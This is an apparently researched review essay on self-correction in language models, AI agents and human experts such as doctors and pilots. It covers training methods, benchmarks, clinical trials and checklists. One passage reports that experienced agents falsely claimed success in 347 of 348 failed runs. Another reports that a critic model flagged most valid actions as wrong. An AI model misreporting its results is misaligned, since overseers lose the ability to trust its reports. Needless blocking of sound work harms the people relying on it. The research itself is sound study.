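Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer wouldn't give the right one the first time. One reply is that correction is a separate skill that ordinary training doesn't teach. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to teach models this skill.

Without training in self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52.6% to 41.4% accuracy on MATH, a set of maths problems, when asked for a second attempt. Researchers first trained it on examples of corrections, but its second attempt was then at most 1.8 points better than its first. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, which were different from the ones it went on to make. It also tended to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing.

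Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. The training has access to the correct answers, but the finished model does not. It has two stages:

1. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second attempt. It also penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. This discourages it from simply giving the same answer twice.
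2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α(*r*₂ − *r*₁). Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus.

If α is 2, for example, a second attempt that corrects a wrong answer earns 1 + 2 = 3. Keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2. This rewards the model most for correcting mistakes and discourages it from changing answers that were already right.

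After this training, the model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the disruption rate fell from about 30% to 2.3%. The change in accuracy between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. On maths, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 of those points, while fixing more wrong answers added only 1.2.

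The results for coding were more encouraging. After training, the share of HumanEval problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro revised from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it revised from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. The model made these revisions to short programs without seeing any test results.

SCoRe is good evidence that a model can learn to review its own work, but not that it will know when to do so, because the researchers always prompted the model's second attempt with an instruction saying that there might be an error. They also trained the model for only one round of correction, on problems much shorter than an agent's run.

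### Training agents to judge actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to agents in *Agentic Critical Training*. At each step of an expert's run, they showed the model the expert's action and one the model had proposed, in random order, and rewarded it for choosing the expert's. They then trained the model to imitate the expert, and gave some versions further reinforcement learning on the task itself.

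The researchers tested two small open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Practice at comparing actions raised scores by an average of 5.85 points when added to imitation training alone, and by 4.12 points when added to imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Extending the ordinary training did not produce the same gains. In one household task, a model trained only by imitation repeated a failed action until the run ended, while one trained to compare actions identified the problem and recovered.

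The trained agents chose better actions in these tests without stopping to criticise their work, so the scores can't show how much a separate self-critique would add. In another experiment, which is closer to the problem of a misreading, the researchers planted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in the model's reasoning. The original model then chose the right action 2.25% of the time, compared with 50.75% for the model trained to compare actions. The trained model scored 86.5% without the planted argument, so bad reasoning still greatly reduced its accuracy.

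*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to judge each action before the agent carries it out. A group of models labelled the actions in 2,500 simulated customer-service runs and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. The critic is a small model trained on these explanations. During a run, it either lets an action through or sends it back to the agent with a reason.

In a test on tasks from four kinds of business, a larger agent without a critic succeeded in 31.7% of single runs and solved 11.5% of tasks on all four tries. With GPT-4.1 as an untrained critic, these figures fell to 22.8% and 6.0%. With the trained critic, they were 30.4% and 19.5%. The trained critic made the agent more consistent without raising its average success rate.

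False alarms explain much of the difference. GPT-4.1 flagged about two thirds of valid actions as wrong, which led the agent to make needless revisions, while the trained critic flagged about 15%. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) similarly reports that an untrained critic could make small agents perform worse, while a trained one assessed their work more accurately.

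CAST only partly supports self-critique, because its critic is a separate model. Saeidi and colleagues also used the critic's feedback to train a small agent to work alone. The share of retail tasks it solved on all four tries rose from 5.2% to 14.8% after training on similar tasks, though ordinary training on successful runs had already raised it to 12.2%. On airline tasks, which were outside its training, the agent's success rate in single runs fell from 13.5% to 9.5%. Adding the critic raised that rate to 20.5%, so the agent still benefited from a separate reviewer on unfamiliar tasks.

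### What reasoning models do when they reflect

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often return to an answer they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often this changes anything. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and a program checked whether each answer was correct. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample.

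More than 90% of the reflections kept the initial answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text the models produced and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how well reflection works. It is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow an answer that is already right. The count also starts only after the first complete answer, so it leaves out any mistakes the model catches earlier. The counted reflections still improved accuracy slightly, whereas unaided self-critique lowered it for the 2023 models.

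Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from better corrections. As with the agents trained to compare actions, training on critical reasoning mostly improved the first try.

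These findings also make it harder to interpret experiments that ask a reasoning model to recheck its work. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that such experiments test an additional revision after the model has already deliberated. A small gain from the extra prompt therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to check its work.

### Which checks newer models make unnecessary

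Another argument for self-critique is that evidence of a model's weakness soon goes out of date. Anthropic has observed that safeguards built around one model's weakness became unnecessary with the next model. An obsolete check adds cost and delay, and can do harm if it interrupts sound work. On this view, developers should be slow to build elaborate external checks for mistakes that the next model may not make.

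Some newer results fit this argument. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool for checking whether the links in their answers worked. GPT-5-nano, a small model, used the tool but ignored its results and kept proposing the same dead links, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its links were dead. With GPT-5.1, the figure dropped to 0.6%, about the same as for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.1 finished within two or three rounds on 87.3% of questions.

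Strong models in 2026 can therefore correct nearly all dead links by themselves if a tool identifies them. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and the tool doesn't detect this.

Progress on errors that no tool reports is less clear. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of its own error can be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the cause. The paper also cites Li (2026), which found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors that are harder to correct. A stronger model also has more correct answers that self-critique could change to wrong ones, so it could gain less from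 self-critique even though it is better at the task.

The argument about outdated safeguards applies better to some checks than to others. A model that reliably detects when it is stuck in a loop would not need Reflexion's loop rule, but it would still benefit from the success test, which provides information about the world that the model may have no other way to get.

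## Whether scheduled pauses and second looks work on people

If people stay stuck because nothing makes them doubt their first idea, forcing them to stop and look again should help. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, because written cases with a known diagnosis make errors easy to count. A forced pause alone has usually helped little, but pauses with instructions on exactly what to examine have done better. Fewer trials have brought in a second person, and they rarely show which part of the arrangement made the difference.

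### Warnings about bias

Debiasing methods try to reduce systematic errors of judgement. The simplest is to teach people about biases and hope they notice their own. Medical teachers often add cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules for situations that commonly mislead. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray should always look for a second.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues trained medical students in these strategies. The training did not reduce the students' errors on computer-based cases. Most of the review's other results are similar. A tool for spotting biases while reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) had no overall effect on errors. A course for junior doctors improved their knowledge of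 biases, but its organisers did not measure whether the doctors made fewer mistakes with patients. Doctors told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate.

One randomised trial in the review did find that mental health professionals who had learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The trial used written cases designed to provoke particular errors, so it isn't clear how much the training would help with ordinary patients.

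O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, made the warning a compulsory step. After each of ten cases, doctors had to complete an on-screen checklist called SLOW before they could continue. It had them consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for doctors without the checklist.

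The checklist group did not take significantly longer, so some doctors may have clicked through it without thinking. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, because it had planned for 168 participants but only 76 of the 300 people recruited gave usable answers. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful. That impression is weak evidence that they looked at the problem differently, as it was for the chess players who believed they were searching for a better move.

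### A second look by the same person

At teaching hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, 47 junior doctors quickly diagnosed 16 written cases. The researchers then told them to go back through all 16 and reconsider every diagnosis carefully before keeping or changing it.

The schedule ensured that the doctors took a second look, but it couldn't ensure that they looked carefully. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 309 to 322.

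The doctors had some idea of where their mistakes were. The diagnoses they changed had originally averaged 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. But they changed only 28 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong, and those replacements averaged just 0.50. The half of the doctors who could reread the whole case changed more diagnoses than those who saw only the main complaint and a photograph, but they were no more accurate.

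A longer second look produced a somewhat better result. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues gave eight difficult cases to 167 doctors who had just sat a Swiss specialist exam. Each doctor wrote a quick diagnosis, saw the case again and then gave a final answer. The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the doctors still got most cases wrong.

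They spent an average of 108 seconds on the second look, about six times as long as the doctors in Hamilton, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. But they were first told to answer as quickly as possible, and no group spent the same total time on a single, unhurried attempt. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra time rather than from returning to a finished answer.

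### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a more specific instruction in 1984. They asked people with strong views on capital punishment to read two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find more fault with the study they disagree with and become more convinced of their original view.

Telling the readers to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. Another group was told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, and this largely removed the bias. This instruction gave people something to do, whereas the general appeal, like Luchins's "Don't be blind", only gave them something to avoid. But the experiment measured how fairly people judged evidence on a disputed question, not whether they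 could replace a wrong answer with a right one.

Hartigan and colleagues write that Edward Hirt and Keith Markman later found that considering any plausible alternative helped about as much as considering the opposite. They add that there is little evidence on whether the technique improves doctors' reasoning.

### Structured reflection

Structured reflection applies a similar idea to diagnosis. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, used this procedure with photographs of skin conditions:

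1. List the features that support the first diagnosis.
2. List the features that count against it.
3. Assume that the first diagnosis is wrong, name two alternatives, and list the evidence for and against each.
4. Choose a final diagnosis.

In their experiment, 33 final-year medical students followed these steps for three and a half minutes per photograph, while 28 others did a word search. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students to a version that asked for two alternatives, a version that asked for six, or a group that gave only a first impression. That group's first impressions were right 47% of the time. Mamede and colleagues had also randomly assigned their doctors to four kinds of second look, three of which used parts of the procedure.

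| Trial | Task before the final diagnosis | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues | Reread the case | 21% | 23% |
| Mamede and colleagues | Reread it and list evidence for the first diagnosis | 24% | 31% |
| Mamede and colleagues | Reread it and list evidence against | 22% | 26% |
| Mamede and colleagues | Reread it and list both | 19% | 25% |
| Costa Filho and colleagues | Word puzzle | 40.5% | 38.4% |
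| Costa Filho and colleagues | Full reflection, two alternatives | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Lambe and colleagues | Full reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 42% |
| Lambe and colleagues | Full reflection, up to six alternatives | 45% | 41% |

The differences between the four kinds of second look in the Swiss trial could easily be due to chance. Doctors who listed evidence for their first diagnosis showed the largest rise, the reverse of what advocates of considering the opposite would expect.

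The skin trial favours reflection, but by less than the final scores suggest. The reflection group finished 11.3 points ahead after starting 5.5 points ahead, and the remaining 5.8 points amount to less than one extra photograph out of 12. The researchers also assigned whole teaching groups alternately, not individual students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Reflection did not make these students better at judging their own work. Their estimates of how many photographs they had diagnosed correctly were not clearly related to their actual scores. If students can't tell whether they are right after a structured review, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they need another review.

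In the trial by Lambe and colleagues, students who reflected changed 70 diagnoses, correcting 30 and turning 40 right answers into wrong ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the trial shows that second looks can lead people, like language models, to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) came closer to testing fixation because it gave doctors a misleading first idea. In the experiment, 36 junior doctors first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes, and reconsidered those four using structured reflection. Hartigan and colleagues report that reflection counteracted the errors the earlier cases had induced. Every doctor reflected on the misleading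 cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the structure from that of a second attempt.

Across many trials, the average effect is positive but modest. Prakash, Ruth Sladek and Lambert Schuwirth pooled trials of guided reflection and found that scores averaged 0.38 standard deviations higher with reflection than without it. A wider analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations for reasoning tools after excluding three studies that had first trained people with the tool. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

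### Missing knowledge or a wrong idea

The results may conflict because many diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge rather than bias. A doctor who has never learned to recognise a disease won't find it by looking again. This would explain why the doctors in Hamilton so often replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

The skin trial offers some support. On the six easier photographs, students who reflected scored 76.8% and the others scored 60.1%. On the six harder ones, the scores were 22.7% and 16.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is tentative. Hartigan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which conscious deliberation helped junior doctors with complex cases but made medical students less accurate.

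Mamede, by contrast, argues that doctors' reasoning goes wrong even when they know enough to solve the case. This may have happened to some students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues. Students listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in just over 40%. Listing several diseases gives a student more chances to include the right one, but many students still wrote down the correct diagnosis and then rejected it while weighing the evidence. Their first impression may have led them to misjudge the evidence, or they may not have known enough about the diseases to tell them apart.

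The two explanations call for different reviewers. If bias is the problem, a colleague with the same training but no attachment to the first diagnosis might be enough. If the problem is missing knowledge, the reviewer must know more or bring new evidence. Trials in which people review their own work can't show which kind of reviewer would have helped.

As a further explanation, Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection works best as a check on an answer someone has already given. Telling doctors to be careful from the start gives them no specific claim to test. The paper also cites an experiment in which checking a heart diagnosis helped only when doctors could examine the patient again. The doctors in Hamilton gained nothing measurable from rereading their cases, although 17 seconds left them little time to use what they reread.

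### Diagnostic checklists

Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, reviewed research published up to February 2022. Of the 14 studies that measured diagnostic results, seven found an improvement, six found none and one was mixed. Studies with weaker designs found a benefit more often. Four of the five that compared performance before and after using a checklist found one, but only two of the six randomised trials did.

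The content of the checklist also seemed to matter. Checklists that set specific tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies, while those that prompted doctors to think differently did so in four of ten. Some checklists did both and count in both groups. A task list for reading an ECG, for instance, includes calculating the heart rate and measuring particular intervals. In one study, errors fell from 279 to 70 after doctors used it. In a randomised trial of a checklist for X-rays with several abnormalities, doctors found 50.1% of the abnormalities with the checklist and 41.9% without it.

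A task list that names each part of an ECG may help because it directs doctors to parts they might otherwise skip after forming a first impression. Given only a general reminder to search harder, the chess players could have kept studying the same squares.

The count of five in seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five successes used the same ECG checklist. That checklist also failed in another study. Results for thinking prompts were also inconsistent. A checklist called TWED, which asks about threats to life, other possible diagnoses, the evidence and the doctor's own state of mind, raised scores from 12.5 to 18.5 out of 50 in one experiment but made no difference in a later one.

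A good checklist can also be useless to someone who has misread the situation. *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* (St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues, 2017) describes how 20 anaesthetic teams managed a simulated heart attack during a caesarean section. Ten teams had an electronic guide with instructions for 36 emergencies, which they were to open once they had made a diagnosis. Teams with the guide carried out or considered 93% of nine recommended steps, compared with 69% for teams working from memory.

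The 93% figure excludes two of the ten teams with the guide. Both decided the patient had an amniotic fluid embolism, a different emergency, and took none of the critical steps for a heart attack. The researchers had planned to exclude such cases because they were studying treatment rather than diagnosis. If those teams were counted as completing none of the nine steps, the share with the guide would be about 74%, not far above the 69% without it. The guide helped teams remember how to treat the problem they had identified, but it didn't keep these two teams from identifying the wrong one.

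### Time-outs and second opinions

A diagnostic time-out is a pause in which staff reconsider what is wrong with a patient. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at a children's hospital where nurses could call a time-out even if the doctor responsible for the diagnosis had no doubts. Nurses called 13 in six months on a 48-bed ward. Nearly half led to further tests or other investigation, and two led to more intensive care.

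The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the time-outs led to better diagnoses. But it suggests that people may underuse an optional check even when someone else can start it. Before the pilot, 28% of 90 nurses said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. Several nurses may have been thinking of the same patient, but 13 time-outs in six months is still low.

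*Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* proposes tying time-outs to events instead. For example, if asthma treatment doesn't work as expected, the doctor should ask whether the patient really has asthma before adding another drug. This addresses a weakness of awareness training, which asks doctors to watch for bias at the very moment they think the diagnosis is settled.

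Hartigan and colleagues found that the effect of second opinions, which bring in a new reviewer, varied in studies of tissue samples and medical images. Extra independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers detected.

The strongest support for a scheduled check by another person comes from a trial in six French emergency departments, which Yonathan Freund and colleagues published in 2018. Doctors discussed their patients with a colleague at three set times each day. Errors that harmed or nearly harmed patients affected 6.4% of patients during periods with these meetings and 10.7% during periods without them. The reduction was clear for near misses but not for serious harm considered separately.

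These meetings combined a timetable, a colleague's judgement and the need to explain each case aloud, any of which could have helped. A fairer test of the colleague's contribution would compare the meetings with scheduled reviews of the same length in which doctors explained their cases to themselves.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has the whole operating team pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. Most of these items guard against slips and lapses. A surgeon who has forgotten the antibiotics can correct the mistake as soon as someone asks, without giving up a theory about the patient.

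In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from a study of a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was in use with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

David Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that surgical checklists had almost no effect on deaths or complications in Ontario. They studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

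Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that the Ontario teams probably hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but someone can tick a box without having the discussion it is meant to record. In the eight-hospital study, by contrast, local teams introduced the checklist with training, and researchers recorded what staff did. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

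Staff ticking boxes without doing the checks is a plausible explanation for the gap between the Ontario and eight-hospital results, but there are others. Ontario's hospitals started with much lower rates of death and complications, so they had less room to improve. The eight-hospital study had no comparison hospitals that went without the checklist over the same period, and its staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. The results show that requiring a checklist doesn't guarantee the benefits seen when a motivated team introduces one, but they don't show how much of the gap came from box-ticking.

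### Landing gates

Airline pilots face a stricter checkpoint as they descend to land. The aircraft must be stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Stable means on the correct path, at the right speed and with the wheels and flaps in position. If the aircraft isn't stable by then, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

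This checkpoint has a fixed trigger, measurable criteria, a second pilot to monitor the approach and a required response. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation estimates that crews land anyway in about 97% of unstable approaches. Most of these landings end safely, so pilots can come to see the limits as overcautious, and a go-around has its own risks and costs.

A crew that continues an approach may therefore have noticed the problem. The instruments show the speed and height, and either pilot can call out a deviation. But the people who decide whether to continue are the ones who flew the approach and want to land.

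## Whether a model notices its own errors in the context that produced them

An agent reviewing its own run is in a similar position to pilots judging their own approach. Experiments show that agents can fixate on a plan and that models can judge their own work too kindly, though the degree of both problems varies widely between models. Telling a model that it wrote something barely affects its judgement, while placing the work in the model's own turns of the conversation has a larger effect.

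### Tools that stop working in mid-run

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards. The examiner then changes the rule without warning and sees how long they keep using the old one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this test for agents.

Each agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns. It had three groups of five tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the other two returned a plain failure message. After 15 turns, the first group stopped working and the second started.

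After 40 turns, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: the second group kept working, the first group came back, or the third group started working for the first time. All three continuations had the same history, which makes the effect of each change easier to see. Each of the four models did 16 runs. The table gives the share of the next 25 turns in which the agent completed the task.

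| Model | Same tools keep working | First tools work again | New tools start working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

All four models had the most trouble with tools that had never worked before. In turns with such tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called none of the working tools 57% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5.

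GPT-5.5 did well partly because it often called several groups in the same turn. This kept it from getting stuck but required extra calls, and only about a quarter of its calls went to the new working group. The other models were much more likely to keep repeating one routine.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to the working group after each of two changes would score 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32.

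GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore act on the failure messages once they had a rule for doing so. The other two models mostly behaved as before even with the rule. However, some of the wrong calls may not have been fixation, since, as Ye points out, an agent can't stick to a group it never settled on.

### Experienced agents that fail where new ones succeed

A failure message at least gives the agent a reason to reconsider. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool changes and the agent gets no such message.

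They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored a meeting's invitees in a field called "attendees", and the other called that field "guests". If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved the meeting with no invitees.

An experienced agent first completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on either the same version or the other. A new agent received only the second task. All agents could search the current documentation or look up what the service had stored.

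In one set of tests, the documentation was incomplete. For instance, it might list priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying which end was highest. Across six models, new agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

When the documentation was complete, new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. The 49% came from tests in which the tool definition sent with the request already listed the new field or value. In those tests, the agent repeated its earlier call about half the time, even though the correction was in its context.

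Experienced agents rarely checked anything first. When only the documentation gave the field names, at most 6% of them searched it, while new agents searched it in every run. In one run, a model wrote in its reasoning that the current definition no longer listed a field, then kept the field because "the tool accepted duration_minutes before". With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

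When agents used the old form and then read back what the service had stored, they noticed and corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Telling agents to read back every result raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. However, these agents made more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was still valid.

Other remedies depended on where the researchers placed them:

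- Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%.
- An instruction to read the documentation, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), lowered success to 29%. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones.
- The same instruction placed next to the final request raised success to 99%. With incomplete documentation, it made every agent search but left success at 25%, because the answer wasn't there.

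Most of these results describe agents that didn't check for errors, which is a narrower problem than being unable to correct them. But some agents also ignored evidence of an error. In one test, the service returned the stored item after every write, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned item showed the error, but the agent did not try again.

The more experience the agents had, the worse they did after a change. Success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. This resembles Luchins's water jar experiments, where people who had practiced one method overlooked a simpler one, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that people and models share a mechanism. Their services were small and artificial, and their agents lacked the built-in step for checking results that some real harnesses provide.

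*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured what embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated environment) believed before an action, just after it, and after seeing its result. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as they acted. Seeing the result moved that belief slightly towards the truth, but not enough to correct it, so they based their next action on the mistaken belief.

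### What search agents do with contrary evidence

A search agent can miss evidence against its answer because its searches never return the evidence, because the agent doesn't open the document that contains it, or because the agent opens the document and still gives the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded which of these happened in 10 models.

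The experiment used 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents. The agents could search by keyword and open documents in full. Because the facts were invented, the agents had little chance of answering from memory.

In one test, the researchers put ten steps of fruitless searching along a misleading trail into an agent's history before it started. A comparison history had the same length and form but no misleading trail. The researchers recorded whether the agent ever switched to the line of search that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the comparison history and 23.5% with the misleading history.

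Seven of the other eight models were also less likely to switch after a dead end than after the comparison history, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and the eighth, MiniMax M2.5, showed no drop. Most models therefore usually switched away from a dead end that the researchers had written for them. In an exploratory test, agents reached dead ends through their own work because search results misled them. Many of those runs ended early, but agents that reached an ordinary search generally switched.

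In another test, a user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check it. This had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table shows the effect on the other six models, in percentage points ("points"), compared with runs in which the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Drop in runs that found contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Share still giving the suggested answer after opening it |
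|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points | 55.0 points | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points | 42.5 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points | 32.5 points | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 0.5 points | 7.0 points | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 0.0 points | 1.5 points | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 0.0 points | 1.0 points | 18% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened it but still sometimes gave the wrong answer. A reviewer that supplied the missing document might help the GPT-5.6 models, but it might help MiniMax less, because MiniMax had often opened that document already.

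Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer also had mixed effects. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened contrary evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. As with the doctors who listed evidence for and against a diagnosis, more exposure to contrary evidence didn't reliably improve the answers.

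The wrong-answer test imperfectly models an agent's own misreading because the suggestion came from a user, and some agents may have been deferring to that person. The search tool also matched keywords, so queries containing the suggested name tended to return documents supporting it. The effects were smaller and less consistent when agents stated their own hypothesis before searching.

An agent can also look fixated because its harness limits its options. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had read a list of research directions but kept working on those where it had recently succeeded. It took up several of the neglected ones only after a person prompted it. But its workflow didn't allow it to return to an earlier branch or develop several designs at once, so any agent using it would have stayed close to its latest success.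 This was a single case with no comparison run.

### The same error in a model's answer and in a user's message

A model that misses an error in its own work may be judging that work too leniently, or it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to show the model the same work both as its own and as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) does this by placing an identical error in two parts of a conversation.

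In Tsui's simplest illustration, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. In one version, the researcher begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue, and the model ends its reply without a correction. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model explains that the answer is 2.

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

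blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

On very easy questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 99.7% of the time when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot on these questions, which is one minus the ratio of the two rates, was about 57%. A blind spot of zero would mean the error's position made no difference.

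The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Two closed models did somewhat better, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that the model did slightly better with its own errors than with errors from elsewhere.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%. The table shows their average accuracy on the three sets of questions.

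| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths with planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder maths with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"Wait" provides no information about the problem, so in many cases the model must already have been able to find the right answer but didn't start looking. The researcher supplied the trigger, and the same model did the review. This supports outside triggers, at least for models that don't reason at length, but weakens the claim that a different reviewer is always necessary.

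Every answer in the test was wrong, so the test can't show how "Wait" would affect correct ones. A model that abandoned every answer would do well on it. This limitation matters because unaided self-critique made GPT-3.5 perform worse.

Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training. Most ordinary training examples contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples in two collections from reasoning models contain dozens of them or more. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

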